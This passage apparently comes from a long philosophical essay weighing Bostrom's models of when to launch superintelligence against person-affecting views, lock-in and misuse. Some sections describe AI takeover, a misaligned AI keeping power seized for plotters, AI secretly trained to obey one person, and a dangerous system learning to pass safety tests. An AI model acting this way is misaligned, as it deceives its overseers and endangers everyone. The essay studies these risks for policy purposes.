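An example with invented rates shows how this produces a short pause. Suppose the risk is 20% when the system is ready, life after launch will be twice as good, and people discount at 3%. If the risk were falling by 10% a year, launching would make sense at any risk below 25%, so nobody would wait. But suppose it is falling by 90% a year at first, which puts the threshold below 2%, so everyone should wait. After three months at that pace, the risk is 11%. Over the next year it halves to 5.6%, still just above the 5.3% threshold for that pace. Progress then slows to 10%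 a year, which raises the threshold to 25%, and it is time to launch after a pause of 15 months.

In the scenarios Bostrom tests, the best pause often lasts months or a few years. When people can also choose how fast to reach the capability, it is often best to get there quickly, so that the productive phase that follows starts sooner. Bostrom sums up this policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

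The advice depends on the assumption that safety research will progress in a burst once researchers have access to the real system. If that access taught them little, there would be no special reason to wait at the end and less reason to hurry to that point. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, doubts that safety research will go so quickly. He argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even with AI helping the research.

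The best length for the pause also depends on conditions during it. If nearly finished systems helped people to build biological weapons or start wars, the death rate would rise and the pause should be shorter. A breakthrough against ageing would make waiting safer. If the rate of age-related decline were about to drop by 90%, people could wait 50 years with a smaller risk of death than they now face in ten. Anyone who wants a long delay therefore has reason to fund research on ageing.

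Using safety tests to decide when to launch works better than fixing any date in advance. In Bostrom's model, a new system's initial risk is unknown and could be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, all equally likely, with an average of 50%. Each time safety work removes another fifth of the risk, developers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. By the first test, the average risk has fallen to 40%. A pass lowers it to 24%, and a failure raises it to 64%. Developers should launch early after a run of passes and keep working after failures. Testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result and a dangerous system can't learn to pass.

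Real pauses can also go wrong. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways, including work moving to less careful countries, military projects being exempt from the rules, and a temporary ban becoming permanent. If chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, development may advance suddenly when it ends. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reaches a related result by comparing how much a month of research protects later development with the danger people face during that month. The comparison is simplest if the laboratory resumes exactly where it stopped, but growing computing power complicates it because the laboratory will have more to work with when it resumes.

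For these reasons Bostrom is most comfortable with a leading developer using some of its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new enforcement agency and ends when a competitor catches up, which at present limits it to a few months. A government moratorium or an international ban could last longer, but Bostrom thinks either is more likely to become permanent.

### Whose clock

The average of 40 years left hides large differences between people. Under the formula for undiscounted years, with safety improving by 10% a year, a young adult with 60 years left should wait until the risk falls to about 13%, while someone with eight years left should accept a 54% risk. People whose lives are going badly also have less to lose and more to gain.

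Many views in public policy give extra weight to benefits for the worse off. Bostrom argues that such a view makes the best date for superintelligence earlier, because the sick and the old have less time left and the poor die younger. Poor countries have younger populations, which narrows the gap in remaining years of life between rich and poor but does not close it.

The conclusion depends on who counts as worse off. Some people think that everyone should have the chance to reach about 70 and that years beyond that add little. On that view the young have the stronger claim, and an early launch endangers their chance of reaching 70, so the best launch date moves much later. Bostrom thinks this view confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients over 80, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining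 year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but it is little evidence of how much anyone would value a nine-hundredth year, and years like that supply most of the benefit in Bostrom's models.

### What a delay costs the living

A simpler calculation uses no discount rate or estimate of safety progress. At 170,000 deaths a day, a one-year delay means 62 million more deaths, or about 0.8% of the eight billion people now alive. A catastrophe would kill all of them. For people alive today, a one-year delay is therefore worthwhile if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by about 0.8 percentage points, and a three-day delay if it cuts the risk by about 0.006 points.

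This assumes that superintelligence would prevent every death from the day it arrives, and that a death during the wait is as great a loss as a death in the catastrophe. If AI could prevent only half of all deaths, the required cut in risk would be half as large. It would also be smaller if AI brought ordinary cures rather than centuries of extra life, since most of the people who die during a delay are old and would gain fewer years. If the launch might fail anyway, some of those who die waiting would not have lived to benefit, so a 20% risk of failure lowers the required cut for a one-year delay from 0.8 to 0.6 percentage points.

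The actual death rate is also less than a third of the 2.5% in Bostrom's models. A constant rate of 1/40 gives the right average remaining lifespan, but it spreads deaths evenly over the years ahead, when most people alive now will die decades from now. The models therefore overstate the number of deaths during a short delay about threefold. With an initial risk of 50%, safety improving by 10% a year and no discounting, using the actual rate would lengthen the best delay from about 9 years to 20. Twenty years is somewhat too long, because today's population would age and die faster during the wait, but the best delay is still longer than in Bostrom's models.

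Anthropic, a leading AI company, provided a test case in November 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files someone would need to steal to copy it. No incident had prompted the decision. The AI Futures Project modelled the effect, and Lifland reports its median estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days.

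If the benefits of superintelligence also arrive three days late, about 510,000 more people die. The delay is worth it for people alive today if the extra work cuts the risk of catastrophe by more than 0.006 percentage points, which is about 1/1,600 of the risk if the risk is 10%. That seems a small reduction to require from six weeks of work on security and alignment at a leading company, though nobody has measured what the work achieved. If the delay had held up the whole field for six weeks, the required reduction would have been 0.09 percentage points.

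The timing does not match Bostrom's advice very well, because Anthropic waited before training the model, when there was no new system to study. A second measure comes closer. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research on making AI more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. But the waits add up over successive models. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the AI Futures Project's model of how AI speeds up its own development and find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. A 60-day wait, the shortest that Amodei proposes for the industry, would delay it by 126 days.

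| Delay to superintelligence | Deaths during the delay | Cut in risk that pays for it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0.5 million | 0.006 points |
| 37 days | 6 million | 0.08 points |
| 126 days | 21 million | 0.3 points |
| 1 year | 62 million | 0.8 points |
| 10 years | 620 million | 8 points |

The last row roughly matches the AI Futures Project's proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, as reported in Axios' *First look* (2026). If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, the delay would have to cut the risk by about eight percentage points to be worthwhile for people alive today. A living person who thinks the risk is 20% could easily accept the delay, but for someone who thinks it is 5%, no amount of safety progress would be enough.

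Amodei is also an example of someone who feels the harm of delay strongly and still wants to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), written two months before the announcement, he recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but calls for slower progress so that safety work can keep up.

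Such delays matter little to a totalist. Even on Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives, a year's delay makes up for the 62 million deaths if it cuts the risk by 0.00006 percentage points. But a totalist can't accept a permanent pause if superintelligence is humanity's only route to a much larger future. So a totalist and someone judging by the interests of people alive today might both worry about a permanent ban, yet disagree by decades about how long a temporary one should last.

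### One patient and eight billion

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent, which surgeons get from their patients before operating. He thinks this omission suggests "a shockingly elitist mindset". Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

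In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom replied to a similar complaint that a patient who makes the final decision can still use an analysis of the options. He said the same is true of superintelligence, whoever ought to decide, and that the actual decision will probably come from a process that is far from ideal. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't show that a company may act on the result, and the comparison with surgery makes that step look easier to justify than it is. The problem is worse because young and old people should accept different levels of risk. If a single launch date applies to everyone, people who should accept a 54% risk would impose it on people who should accept only 13%, and a majority vote would not remove that conflict.

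Surgery also differs from launching superintelligence in that a patient's children, friends and unfinished projects go on after the patient dies, while a failed launch would end those too. Häggström expects that most people, if asked what risk of everyone dying they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would reject even 1% and doubt the questioner's sanity.

Bostrom considers people's concern for one another, but only for people already alive. Grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while the young may want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake, so he expects the two to roughly cancel out. This leaves out many people's wish for humanity, or at least their own descendants, to continue. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) explains why this wish matters. For a purely selfish person, dying is equally bad whether or not everyone else dies too. People who care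 about their descendants can partly make up for their own deaths by having children, but this doesn't help if humanity goes extinct.

Even a weak preference for humanity's survival greatly changes the best launch date. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, with no discounting. Under Bostrom's formula, the best time to launch is then after about nine years, when the risk is 32% and people now alive would gain an average of 774 more years. If they would give up a tenth of those years to make humanity's survival more likely, they should wait about 22 years, when the risk is 16%. The average number of years gained changes little for launch dates near the best one, so people now alive can make posterity much safer by giving up a modest share of their own expected years.

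Bostrom accepts that people have such preferences but defers them to a separate analysis. He claims only that the person-affecting stance may be one part of a more complicated view, not that it is correct overall. Häggström calls the paper's statement of its limits "a kind of deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions that policymakers may nevertheless act on. Bostrom does say that his models alone don't support any policy, but he doesn't attach that qualification to the surgery comparison, which is the part people are most likely to remember.

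Another objection concerns how the models count deaths. Bostrom notes that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. The launch-or-never model therefore treats a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone as equivalent to one that is certain to kill 97% of people and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous. But anyone who cares at all about the future should prefer it to the first, because the survivors could have children and rebuild. It is therefore hard to see how someone who rejects the second option could accept the first.

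Bostrom replies that the 97% figure marks where life expectancy stops rising and was never meant as an acceptable level of risk. He adds that killing people by lottery may be worse than letting technology advance, even if the consequences are the same, and that the lottery has much more unequal results, which matters to egalitarians. The point about inequality is good, because a catastrophe that kills everyone leaves no one better off than anyone else. The distinction between killing and letting technology advance is less convincing when a company knowingly launches a system with a large chance of killing people who never agreed to it. The objection also doesn't depend on the extreme figure. Launching is still the better choice in the later models at risks such as 32%, and few people would accept the certain death of a third of humanity in return for long lives for the rest.

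If the death rate and the pace of safety work stay the same, advising the living to wait nine years does not lead to endless delay. They should launch once the risk falls to a certain level, and each year of progress shortens the remaining wait. The launch could still be delayed endlessly if each new generation has its own reasons to put it off, or if people always shrink from an immediate risk.

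### What the living should fund first

In Bostrom's models, people alive today have a stronger reason to speed up alignment research than to slow AI down. In the same example, with a 50% initial risk falling by 5% a year, an immediate launch gives people an average of 700 more years and a perfectly timed one gives them 774. If research were twice as productive, so that the risk fell by 10% a year, the best launch would give them 910. Faster safety work thus adds 136 years, nearly twice the 74 added by perfect timing, and unlike a pause it does not make anyone wait longer for a cure. Work that developers can do quickly once a system exists, such as preparing tests in advance, is especially valuable because it lets them get more done during the final pause.

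Slowing development comes next, but only as a short pause late in the process. A long slowdown before the capability exists is worthwhile for people who think the risk is high and safety research is moderately slow, and for people who care about what happens after their own deaths. Safeguards against misuse matter about as much as a late pause. An engineered pandemic that killed 1% of the world's population would kill 80 million people, more than would die because of a year's delay, and a pause only makes sense if people are reasonably safe while it lasts. Bostrom's models do not change the rank of cultural practices.

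These calculations give no value to preventing lock-in, because they assume that every launch ends either in universal death or in long, good lives. But a successful launch could also leave a few people with permanent power over everyone else. Someone who expects to live for another 1,400 years has far more to lose from that than someone with 40 years left.

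## Lock-in and the people who will live under it

Most of the people who would live under a permanent dictatorship have not been born yet. A view that counts only people alive today leaves them out, and many holders of person-affecting views think that goes too far. They deny that we have to create happy people, but they want whoever lives in the future to live well. They therefore see the risk of extinction as very different from the risk of a future full of people whose lives go badly.

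### A large population either way

Greaves and MacAskill base their argument on "persistent states", conditions of the world that last for an extremely long time once they begin. Extinction is the clearest example, since humanity has almost no chance of evolving again. If the world may soon settle into one of several persistent states, some much better than others, and we can change the odds, then the effects of what we do now would last, whereas the effects of most actions fade.

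Advanced AI could produce two persistent states besides extinction. In an AI takeover, a superintelligent system with its own goals gathers resources, prevents anyone from interfering, and kills or permanently suppresses people. In an entrenched dictatorship, an authoritarian country builds superintelligence first and uses its lead to dominate the world. Its leader then hands power to an AI that shares the leader's goals. In both cases, the value of the future depends largely on the ruling system's goals.

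Either state could have a large population. More resources and workers would help a ruler build grand temples or pursue scientific research, so a ruler with either goal has a reason to settle other planets and populate them. A dictator might also want many human followers. Greaves and MacAskill conclude that work on these dangers mostly affects how good future lives are, rather than whether there are any. This work should therefore matter even to someone who thinks an empty universe is no loss.

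This reasoning is weaker for an AI takeover than for a dictatorship, because the workers might all be AI systems. Greaves and MacAskill think such systems could be conscious, in which case their welfare would count. If they are not conscious and the humans are dead, nobody is left to be harmed, and a person-affecting view should treat the takeover as extinction.

### Different choices, different people

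The non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous in 1984, makes it harder than it seems to say that a dictatorship would be bad for the people born under it. Each person comes from one particular egg and sperm, so even a small change in when a couple conceives leads to a different child. A world dictatorship would change where people live, whom they meet and when they have children. Wilkinson (2023) notes in *How to neglect the long term* that any action with such wide effects leads to an almost entirely different population within several centuries.

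The dictatorship's subjects could therefore never have lived in a free society. If someone had prevented the regime, other people would have existed in their place. As long as the subjects' lives are worth living, the dictatorship has not made them worse off.

The table gives an invented example. Preventing the dictatorship lowers the welfare of each person alive today by one unit, and a trillion people will live later in either case. For simplicity, the regime begins only after today's people have died.

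| Group | Free society | Dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion people alive today | 49 each | 50 each |
| Group A, 1 trillion future people | never exist under the other outcome; 80 each | never exist |
| Group B, 1 trillion future people | never exist | 10 each |

A narrow view compares each individual only with the same individual in the other outcome. Only today's people exist in both outcomes, and they do slightly better if they let the dictatorship happen. Members of Group B cannot complain, because their lives are good and could not have been better. Members of Group A cannot complain either, because they would never exist. A narrow view therefore doesn't require today's people to prevent the dictatorship, however little they would lose by doing so and however many people will live later. Some narrow views permit them to prevent it for the sake of Group A's good lives.

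A wide view first compares today's people with themselves, then pairs each member of Group A with a counterpart in Group B. Each pair gains 70 units from the free society. The total gain of 70 trillion units outweighs the loss of 8 billion, so on this view today's people must prevent the dictatorship.

In reality the two future populations would differ in size. Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, describes a wide view that can handle this. It adds up three things:

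- the effect on people who exist in both outcomes
- the difference in welfare for as many future people as the two outcomes have in common
- the welfare of any extra people in the larger population, but only if their lives are bad.

Suppose the dictatorship would have three trillion subjects instead of one trillion. The extra two trillion have fairly good lives, but those lives don't count in the regime's favor, so the free society is still better by 70 trillion units before subtracting the cost. If every subject's welfare were −10, the free society would be better by 90 trillion units for the matched people and would also avoid 20 trillion units of misery among the extra ones.

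Now suppose the alternative to the free society is extinction. Every future person in the free society is then an extra person with a good life, so a wide view gives no weight to their absence, even though it can give enormous weight to lock-in.

Thomas extends the view to uncertain choices by replacing numbers of people and welfare totals with their expected values. In the table's example, today's people should give up their one unit each if doing so lowers the chance of the dictatorship by more than about 0.011 percentage points.

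Greaves and MacAskill reject narrow views as implausible because such views cannot compare outcomes that contain different people. Wilkinson makes the objection more precise. The free society in the table has more total welfare than the dictatorship (80.4 trillion units against 10.4 trillion), higher average welfare and less inequality. Anyone who denies that it is the better outcome must appeal to something other than these three measures.

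Defenders of narrow views do say this, on the grounds that the dictatorship is better for some people and worse for nobody, and that an act wrongs no one if no one has a complaint about it. A growing number of philosophers accept this reasoning for parents who could have had a happier child by waiting. It is harder to accept when a trillion people live far worse lives than a different trillion would have lived, and everyone alive today benefits only slightly.

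Wide views avoid that result but lose part of what makes person-affecting views attractive. Thornley observes that they are hard to reconcile with the principle that an outcome can be better only if it is better for somebody. On the usual person-affecting account, the free society isn't better for Group A than never existing, and it isn't better for Group B either.

### When the lives are bad

The subjects in the table have lives worth living, but people under a permanent regime could have far worse lives. Person-affecting views usually make an exception for awful lives, which philosophers call the asymmetry. Misery counts against creating a life, but happiness does not oblige anyone to create one. The usual explanation is that a person created into a miserable life has a complaint, while nobody exists to complain about a happy life that never began.

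Some person-affecting views are symmetric, giving no weight to creating either good lives or bad ones. Thornley tests these views with the case of Nikita, who makes existing people slightly worse off to prevent the creation of a huge number of awful lives. Symmetric views imply that she acts wrongly, which few people can believe.

If Group B's welfare falls from 10 to −10, the asymmetry reverses the narrow verdict. Each of the trillion subjects has a complaint, and their misery totals 10 trillion units, against a loss of 8 billion. Their complaint holds even though they could not have lived in a free society, because it is about having a miserable life at all. Thomas concludes that a great many views support reducing the number and severity of bad future lives, even at some sacrifice to people alive today.

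The asymmetry also seems to give us a duty to let humanity die out. Any long future will include some miserable lives, and their misery would count against that future while nobody's happiness would count for it. Thomas answers by distinguishing reasons that require an act from reasons that merely justify it. Happy lives can't require us to continue the species, but they can justify continuing it even though some lives will be bad.

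In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer (2024) uses the same distinction to explain why it can be wrong to create a person whose life is well worth living. Any suffering in a life is a reason against creating it. Happiness in that life can justify creating it, but only to the extent that the alternative would contain less happiness. Suppose we could create Amy, with 60 years of happiness and six months of suffering, or Bobby, with 60 years of happiness and no suffering. If the only alternative were to create nobody, Amy's happiness would justify her suffering. But Bobby would be just as happy, so nothing justifies creating Amy instead of him.

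Pummer applies this to climate policy and vaccines, and it also extends to dictatorship. Subjects who live in fear of the police suffer in ways that free people would not, and they get no additional happiness in return. It would therefore be wrong to bring about such a regime even if its subjects were glad to be alive.

A regime that kept everyone placidly content is a harder case. If Amy would have 40 happy years, Bobby would have 60, and neither would suffer, Pummer thinks we may create either. But if both lives contain six months of suffering, Pummer holds that Bobby's extra happiness "silences" much of the reason against creating him, so creating Amy is wrong again. Since nearly every life contains some suffering, locking in a placid regime would usually be wrong too. Silencing is the least secure part of the view, though, because Pummer adopts it for its plausible verdicts in cases like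 these and leaves open exactly how it works.

A dictatorship might also keep most people barely happy while it tortures a few. Pummer suspects that billions of very happy lives could justify creating one miserable life as an unavoidable side effect, but that no number of barely happy lives could. If so, such a regime would be unacceptable even if the average subject had a life worth living.

### When living people live for a very long time

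The non-identity problem does not arise for necessary people, who exist whatever we do. There are few of them compared with the future population, and most have only decades left. But medicine might extend their lives enormously, as Bostrom assumes in his models of superintelligence, so people alive today could have astronomical stakes of their own. Eight billion people with 40 years left each have 320 billion years of life between them. With 1,400 years left each, they would have about 11 trillion. Even a 1% chance of living for a million years adds 10,000 expected years per person, or 80 trillion in all.

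Two stranger possibilities could enlarge the group of necessary people. The first is that future technology might copy minds. If both copies count as continuing the original person, today's population could grow without limit and still consist of necessary people, but copying adds no necessary people if it ends the original person's existence and creates two new people. The second is that there may be distant civilisations that our actions have not yet affected. Their present members exist whatever we do, and if they live long enough, the kind of civilisation that spreads from Earth could matter a great deal to them. Both possibilities depend on large unknowns, so they are a weaker basis for policy than the possibility of longer human lives.

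Life extension raises the stakes of both extinction and lock-in, because extinction would take away the same 1,400 years that a dictatorship would spoil. For people alive today, lock-in is therefore worse than extinction only if life under the regime would be worse than death. The argument also depends on the dictator sharing the medicine. If he kept it for a small circle of allies, everyone else would spend only an ordinary lifetime under the regime.

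### Thornley's dilemma

Thornley, in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, argues that neither narrow nor wide views are acceptable. The case against narrow views uses three options:

| Option | Amy's welfare | Bobby's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Create Amy only | 1 | never exists |
| Create Bobby only | never exists | 100 |
| Create both | 10 | 10 |

When the only options are creating Amy alone and creating Bobby alone, a narrow view permits either. If we can also create both, the view faces a problem whichever options it permits. If creating Amy alone is still permissible, we may leave her with a welfare of 1 when she could have had 10 and Bobby could have had a good life too. If creating both is permissible, we may take 90 units of welfare from Bobby just to give Amy a mediocre life. If only creating Bobby alone is permissible, then adding an option that nobody may choose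 has made it wrong to create Amy alone. Thornley compares this last case to a diner who orders apple pie instead of blueberry, hears that there is also cherry, and switches to blueberry.

For wide views, Thornley imagines two levers. Pulling the first creates Amy at welfare 1, and pulling the second prevents the creation of Bobby at welfare 100. If someone has tied the levers together, we can only pull both or neither, and a wide view says that pulling both is wrong. Now untie them, and suppose we pull the first lever and later consider the second. There are three things a wide view could say, and Thornley finds each implausible:

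- Pulling both levers is permissible now that they are no longer tied together.
- Creating Amy was already wrong, although she has a good life and we could still create Bobby.
- Pulling the second lever is wrong, but only because we pulled the first.

The last answer makes past choices matter in odd ways. Before advising a friend on whether to have a child, we would need to know how happy their existing children are and whether they once declined to have a happier one.

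Defenders of narrow views can reply that the pie story is misleading because the diner has no reason to switch, whereas the option of creating both people gives Amy a new complaint about being left at 1. Thornley answers that this complaint is a reason to create both people, which would help Amy, but not to create Bobby alone, which would do nothing for her. This answer is convincing, and it leaves defenders of narrow views without a good explanation of why the third option matters.

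Defenders of wide views might say that it is careless to create only the worse-off person when it would have been easy to do better. People who did not know which of them would exist might want us to create both or neither, but they would never ask us to create only the worse-off one. Thornley objects that an intention cannot by itself make an act wrong, least of all an intention not to create someone, which person-affecting views treat as morally neutral. A more modest reply is that morality may have no complete theory of what we owe to possible people, and that a few minimal rules are enough, such as not creating bad lives and not choosing much worse lives for no good reason. These rules would still forbid allowing a permanent dictatorship that someone could easily prevent.

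The dilemma barely weakens the case against lock-in. A worldwide dictatorship and a free society can't occupy the same planets at the same time, so this choice resembles the one with the levers tied together, where the answer is clear under wide views. If Thornley is right that person-affecting views are false, the dictatorship is also bad under most of the alternatives, including totalism. The case for preventing extinction would change more. Thornley concludes that individuals and governments should probably do more to prevent it, because the happiness of future generations would then be a reason to. Preventing lock-in would still matter, but it would lose its special priority over preventing extinction.

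### How AI could make a regime last

Past dictatorships have ended when rulers died, soldiers refused orders or foreign powers intervened. In Greaves and MacAskill's scenario, AI removes all three threats. Programmers could write the leader's goals into an AI successor, or the AI could learn them from the leader's speech and behaviour. The successor might even be a digital emulation of the leader's brain.

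A regime can keep its goals unchanged partly through ordinary error correction. Suppose it stores five copies of its founding instructions, compares them every year and repairs any that differ from the majority. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of being corrupted in a year, the chance that at least three are corrupted in the same year is about one in 100,000. With 15 copies, the chance that a majority are corrupted is less than one in a trillion. The main danger to the regime is a problem that affects every copy at once, such as a flaw in the original instructions or a rival that gains access to the whole system. The regime must also interpret old instructions in situations their writers did not foresee.

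The claim that AI could keep a society stable for billions of years has had thin support. *Weak point in “most important century”*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, lists lock-in among the weakest parts of the blog's own essay series and calls the main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". The technical backing at that time was a set of informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel, and Greaves and MacAskill also rely on unpublished work by Riedel. A later and much fuller report by Lukas Finnveden, Riedel and Carl Shulman argues that it is technically feasible for advanced AI to preserve detailed values and pursue them for millions or even trillions of years, but this leaves open how likely anyone is to use AI that way.

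A group must also take power before it can entrench itself, and *AI-enabled coups* (2025) describes how a small group could use AI to do so. An ordinary coup needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse. AI systems that could do their jobs would remove that check. A head of state might order that military AI obey one person. An employee of an AI company might train its systems to obey someone in secret, and governments might then buy those systems. Or a few executives might keep exclusive use of a system far better at hacking and strategy than anyone else's. Power could also concentrate without a coup, if wealth gathers in a few hands and citizens can no longer understand what is happening.

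Preventing human coups also removes one of the easier routes to an AI takeover. A comment on *AI-enabled coups* points out that plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power and could not easily use people to control it. A misaligned system could then keep the power for itself.

### Which dangers come first

The earlier example can show how each view ranks the dangers. Everyone alive again gives up one unit of welfare to reduce a single risk, and the alternative to each disaster is the free society. In extinction, each living person loses their remaining 50 units. Each of the dictatorship's trillion subjects has a welfare of 10 if it is mild and −10 if it is cruel. The table shows the smallest cut in risk, in percentage points, that would make the sacrifice worthwhile.

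| View | Extinction | Mild dictatorship | Cruel dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totalism | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Wide | 2 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Narrow, with the asymmetry | 2 | no cut is enough | 0.08 |
| Narrow, without the asymmetry | 2 | no cut is enough | no cut is enough |

The exact figures depend on invented welfare levels, but the pattern holds whenever the future population is much larger than the present one. Totalists give all three dangers similar priority. Wide views give both dictatorships much higher priority than extinction. Narrow views with the asymmetry give only the cruel dictatorship higher priority than extinction, while narrow views without it count only what happens to necessary people. Pummer's view is closer to the wide views in practice, because a mild dictatorship would almost certainly contain avoidable suffering.

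On a wide view, alignment research loses the value of preserving future generations but keeps much of its other value. It still protects people alive today and helps prevent takeovers that would leave many conscious beings living badly. It does not by itself prevent a human dictatorship, because an AI that does what its users intend would serve a dictator too. The most valuable alignment research therefore also makes power harder to seize, for example by finding hidden loyalties in a model or training it to refuse unlawful orders. Work that only makes systems more obedient to whoever controls them is worth less. But neglecting alignment would not protect anyone from coups, because a plotter with a misaligned AI might end up giving the AI control of the world.

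Someone with a wide view should put preventing lock-in first, with alignment research close behind. Slowing development comes next, because it gives countries time to agree on who may control powerful systems. The main competitors would have to slow down together, though, since a free country that did so alone might let an authoritarian rival take the lead. Safeguards against misuse matter mainly for the sake of people alive today, unless an attack could bring down a government and let a small group replace it. Preserving cultural practices still ranks last, although keeping many of them alive would help counter any narrowing of culture through AI use.

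Someone who combines a narrow view with the asymmetry should keep alignment research and safeguards against misuse as top priorities, for the sake of people alive today. They should give equal priority to preventing extreme suffering, including through lock-in work aimed at stopping the most cruel regimes. They have much less reason to fund efforts to prevent a dull but tolerable dictatorship that would begin after everyone now alive has died.

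## Misuse and harms to identifiable people

In 1984 Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before. In Parfit's view, as Alexandrie and Eden (2023) recount in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, the deaths of the last 1% are a greater loss than the deaths of the other 99% if all generations count equally, because they prevent every later generation from existing. They are the smaller loss if only the present generation counts.

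With eight billion people alive, the smaller war kills 7.92 billion and the larger one also kills the remaining 80 million. For someone who counts only people alive today, the smaller war is therefore slightly more than 99% as bad as extinction, because the survivors would have to live in a ruined world. But for a totalist who expects the survivors to rebuild and accepts Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives, losing the last 80 million people is more than 12,000 times as bad as losing everyone else.

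The two views differ just as much on misuse. Suppose an attack that would kill a tenth of the population is ten times as likely as extinction and equally easy to prevent. Someone who counts only people alive today would put the same effort into preventing each. A totalist who expects recovery from the attack would put equal effort into both only if the attack were about 125,000 times as likely as extinction.

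A wide person-affecting view can even give more weight to preventing the smaller war than to preventing extinction. In the last section's example, each living person has 50 units of welfare left to lose and a trillion people would live later. Killing 99% of the living would destroy 396 billion units, compared with 400 billion for extinction. But suppose humanity recovers its numbers after the smaller war and each of those trillion people is one unit worse off because of it. A wide view then adds a trillion units to the loss from the war, but nothing to the loss from extinction, because no later people would exist to be worse off.

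### Whether humanity would recover

Totalists' low ranking of misuse depends on the assumption that the population would return to its old path after a disaster. Alexandrie and Eden test this assumption against standard economic models of how many children people have. For the sake of argument, they accept totalism and do not discount later lives.

If governments care only about living people and have already spread their money so that another dollar does those people equal good whichever disaster it helps prevent, a longtermist with money to add should calculate a ratio for each disaster. The ratio is the share of all present and future lives the disaster would destroy, divided by the share of current lives it would destroy. For extinction both shares are 100%, so the ratio is 1. A disaster that kills half of humanity has a ratio near zero if the population soon recovers, and a ratio of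 1 if the population stays half as large as it would have been.

| Main influence on family size | What happens after half the population dies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Social norms | Couples have as many children as before, so the population stays half as large | 1 |
| Limited natural resources (the Malthusian model) | Survivors have more land each and can afford more children, so numbers recover | Below 1 |
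| Wages and wealth (the Barro-Becker model) | Labour is scarce and wages rise, so time spent on children costs more and people have fewer | Above 1 |

The last row reflects one choice of parameters, under which the population partly recovers from losses below 13%, larger losses grow over time, and the ratio is highest for disasters that kill about 35% of people. Alexandrie and Eden warn against drawing much from these numbers. A more robust result is that preventing a war that kills half the people and destroys half the factories, buildings and machines would be as cost-effective as preventing extinction. After such a war, each survivor would have as much capital as before, so wages and family sizes would stay the same and the population would remain half as large.

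To show that people could buy something of this kind, they describe a package that saves a child with bednets for $5,000 and adds $40,000 of capital, roughly the world's capital stock per person. If the population stays larger by the same proportion forever, then with 10²⁴ future lives, each $100 spent on the package adds 275 billion lives. That is more than 1,000 times Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate for preventing pandemics, but just over a quarter of their main estimate for AI safety, which is a trillion lives per $100.

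The calculation also combines assumptions that fit together badly. Most of the 10²⁴ lives depend on settling the galaxy, where the supply of stars and energy would probably limit the population. In that Malthusian case, one more child today makes no lasting difference to population size. Alexandrie and Eden acknowledge that AI could bring such limits back, and they offer the combination of assumptions as an illustration rather than a recommendation. Their method also assumes that governments already spend sensibly on each risk to protect people alive today. If governments neglect AI risk, as Shulman and Thornley believe, money for AI safety does more good than the ratio implies.

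Even so, a totalist can't dismiss misuse merely because survivors could rebuild. If the population never recovered, a totalist, too, would consider an attack that killed half of humanity half as bad as extinction.

### Comparing complaints one by one

All of these views add up gains and losses across people, which some philosophers think is a mistake. Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, imagines a driverless train heading towards an unconscious man. A bystander can stop it, but this will make all the passengers very late. It seems she must stop it however many passengers there are, even though enough small inconveniences would outweigh a death if we could add them together. One explanation is that nobody suffers the sum of the delays. Another is that weighing the delays against the man's life fails to take seriously what he stands to lose.

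On complaint-based views, a person has a complaint against a choice if another option would have been better for them, and the strength of the complaint depends on how much better. T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, the best-known view of this kind, requires us to be able to justify an act to each person it affects. On strict versions, we compare complaints in pairs and satisfy the strongest, however many people have weaker ones. More moderate versions let complaints add up when they are similar in strength. The complaints of ten people facing paralysis could then outweigh that of one person facing death, but the complaints of any number of people with headaches could not.

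Curran applies these views to a philanthropist, Arthur, who can pay for an operation that will almost certainly save ten dying patients. He could instead fund AI security research for a country of 100 million people, which would halve each person's one-in-a-million risk of dying in an AI catastrophe. The research would save 50 lives in expectation. But the operation would raise each patient's chance of survival by nearly 100 percentage points, while the research would raise each citizen's by 0.00005, so on a complaint-based view Arthur should save the patients.

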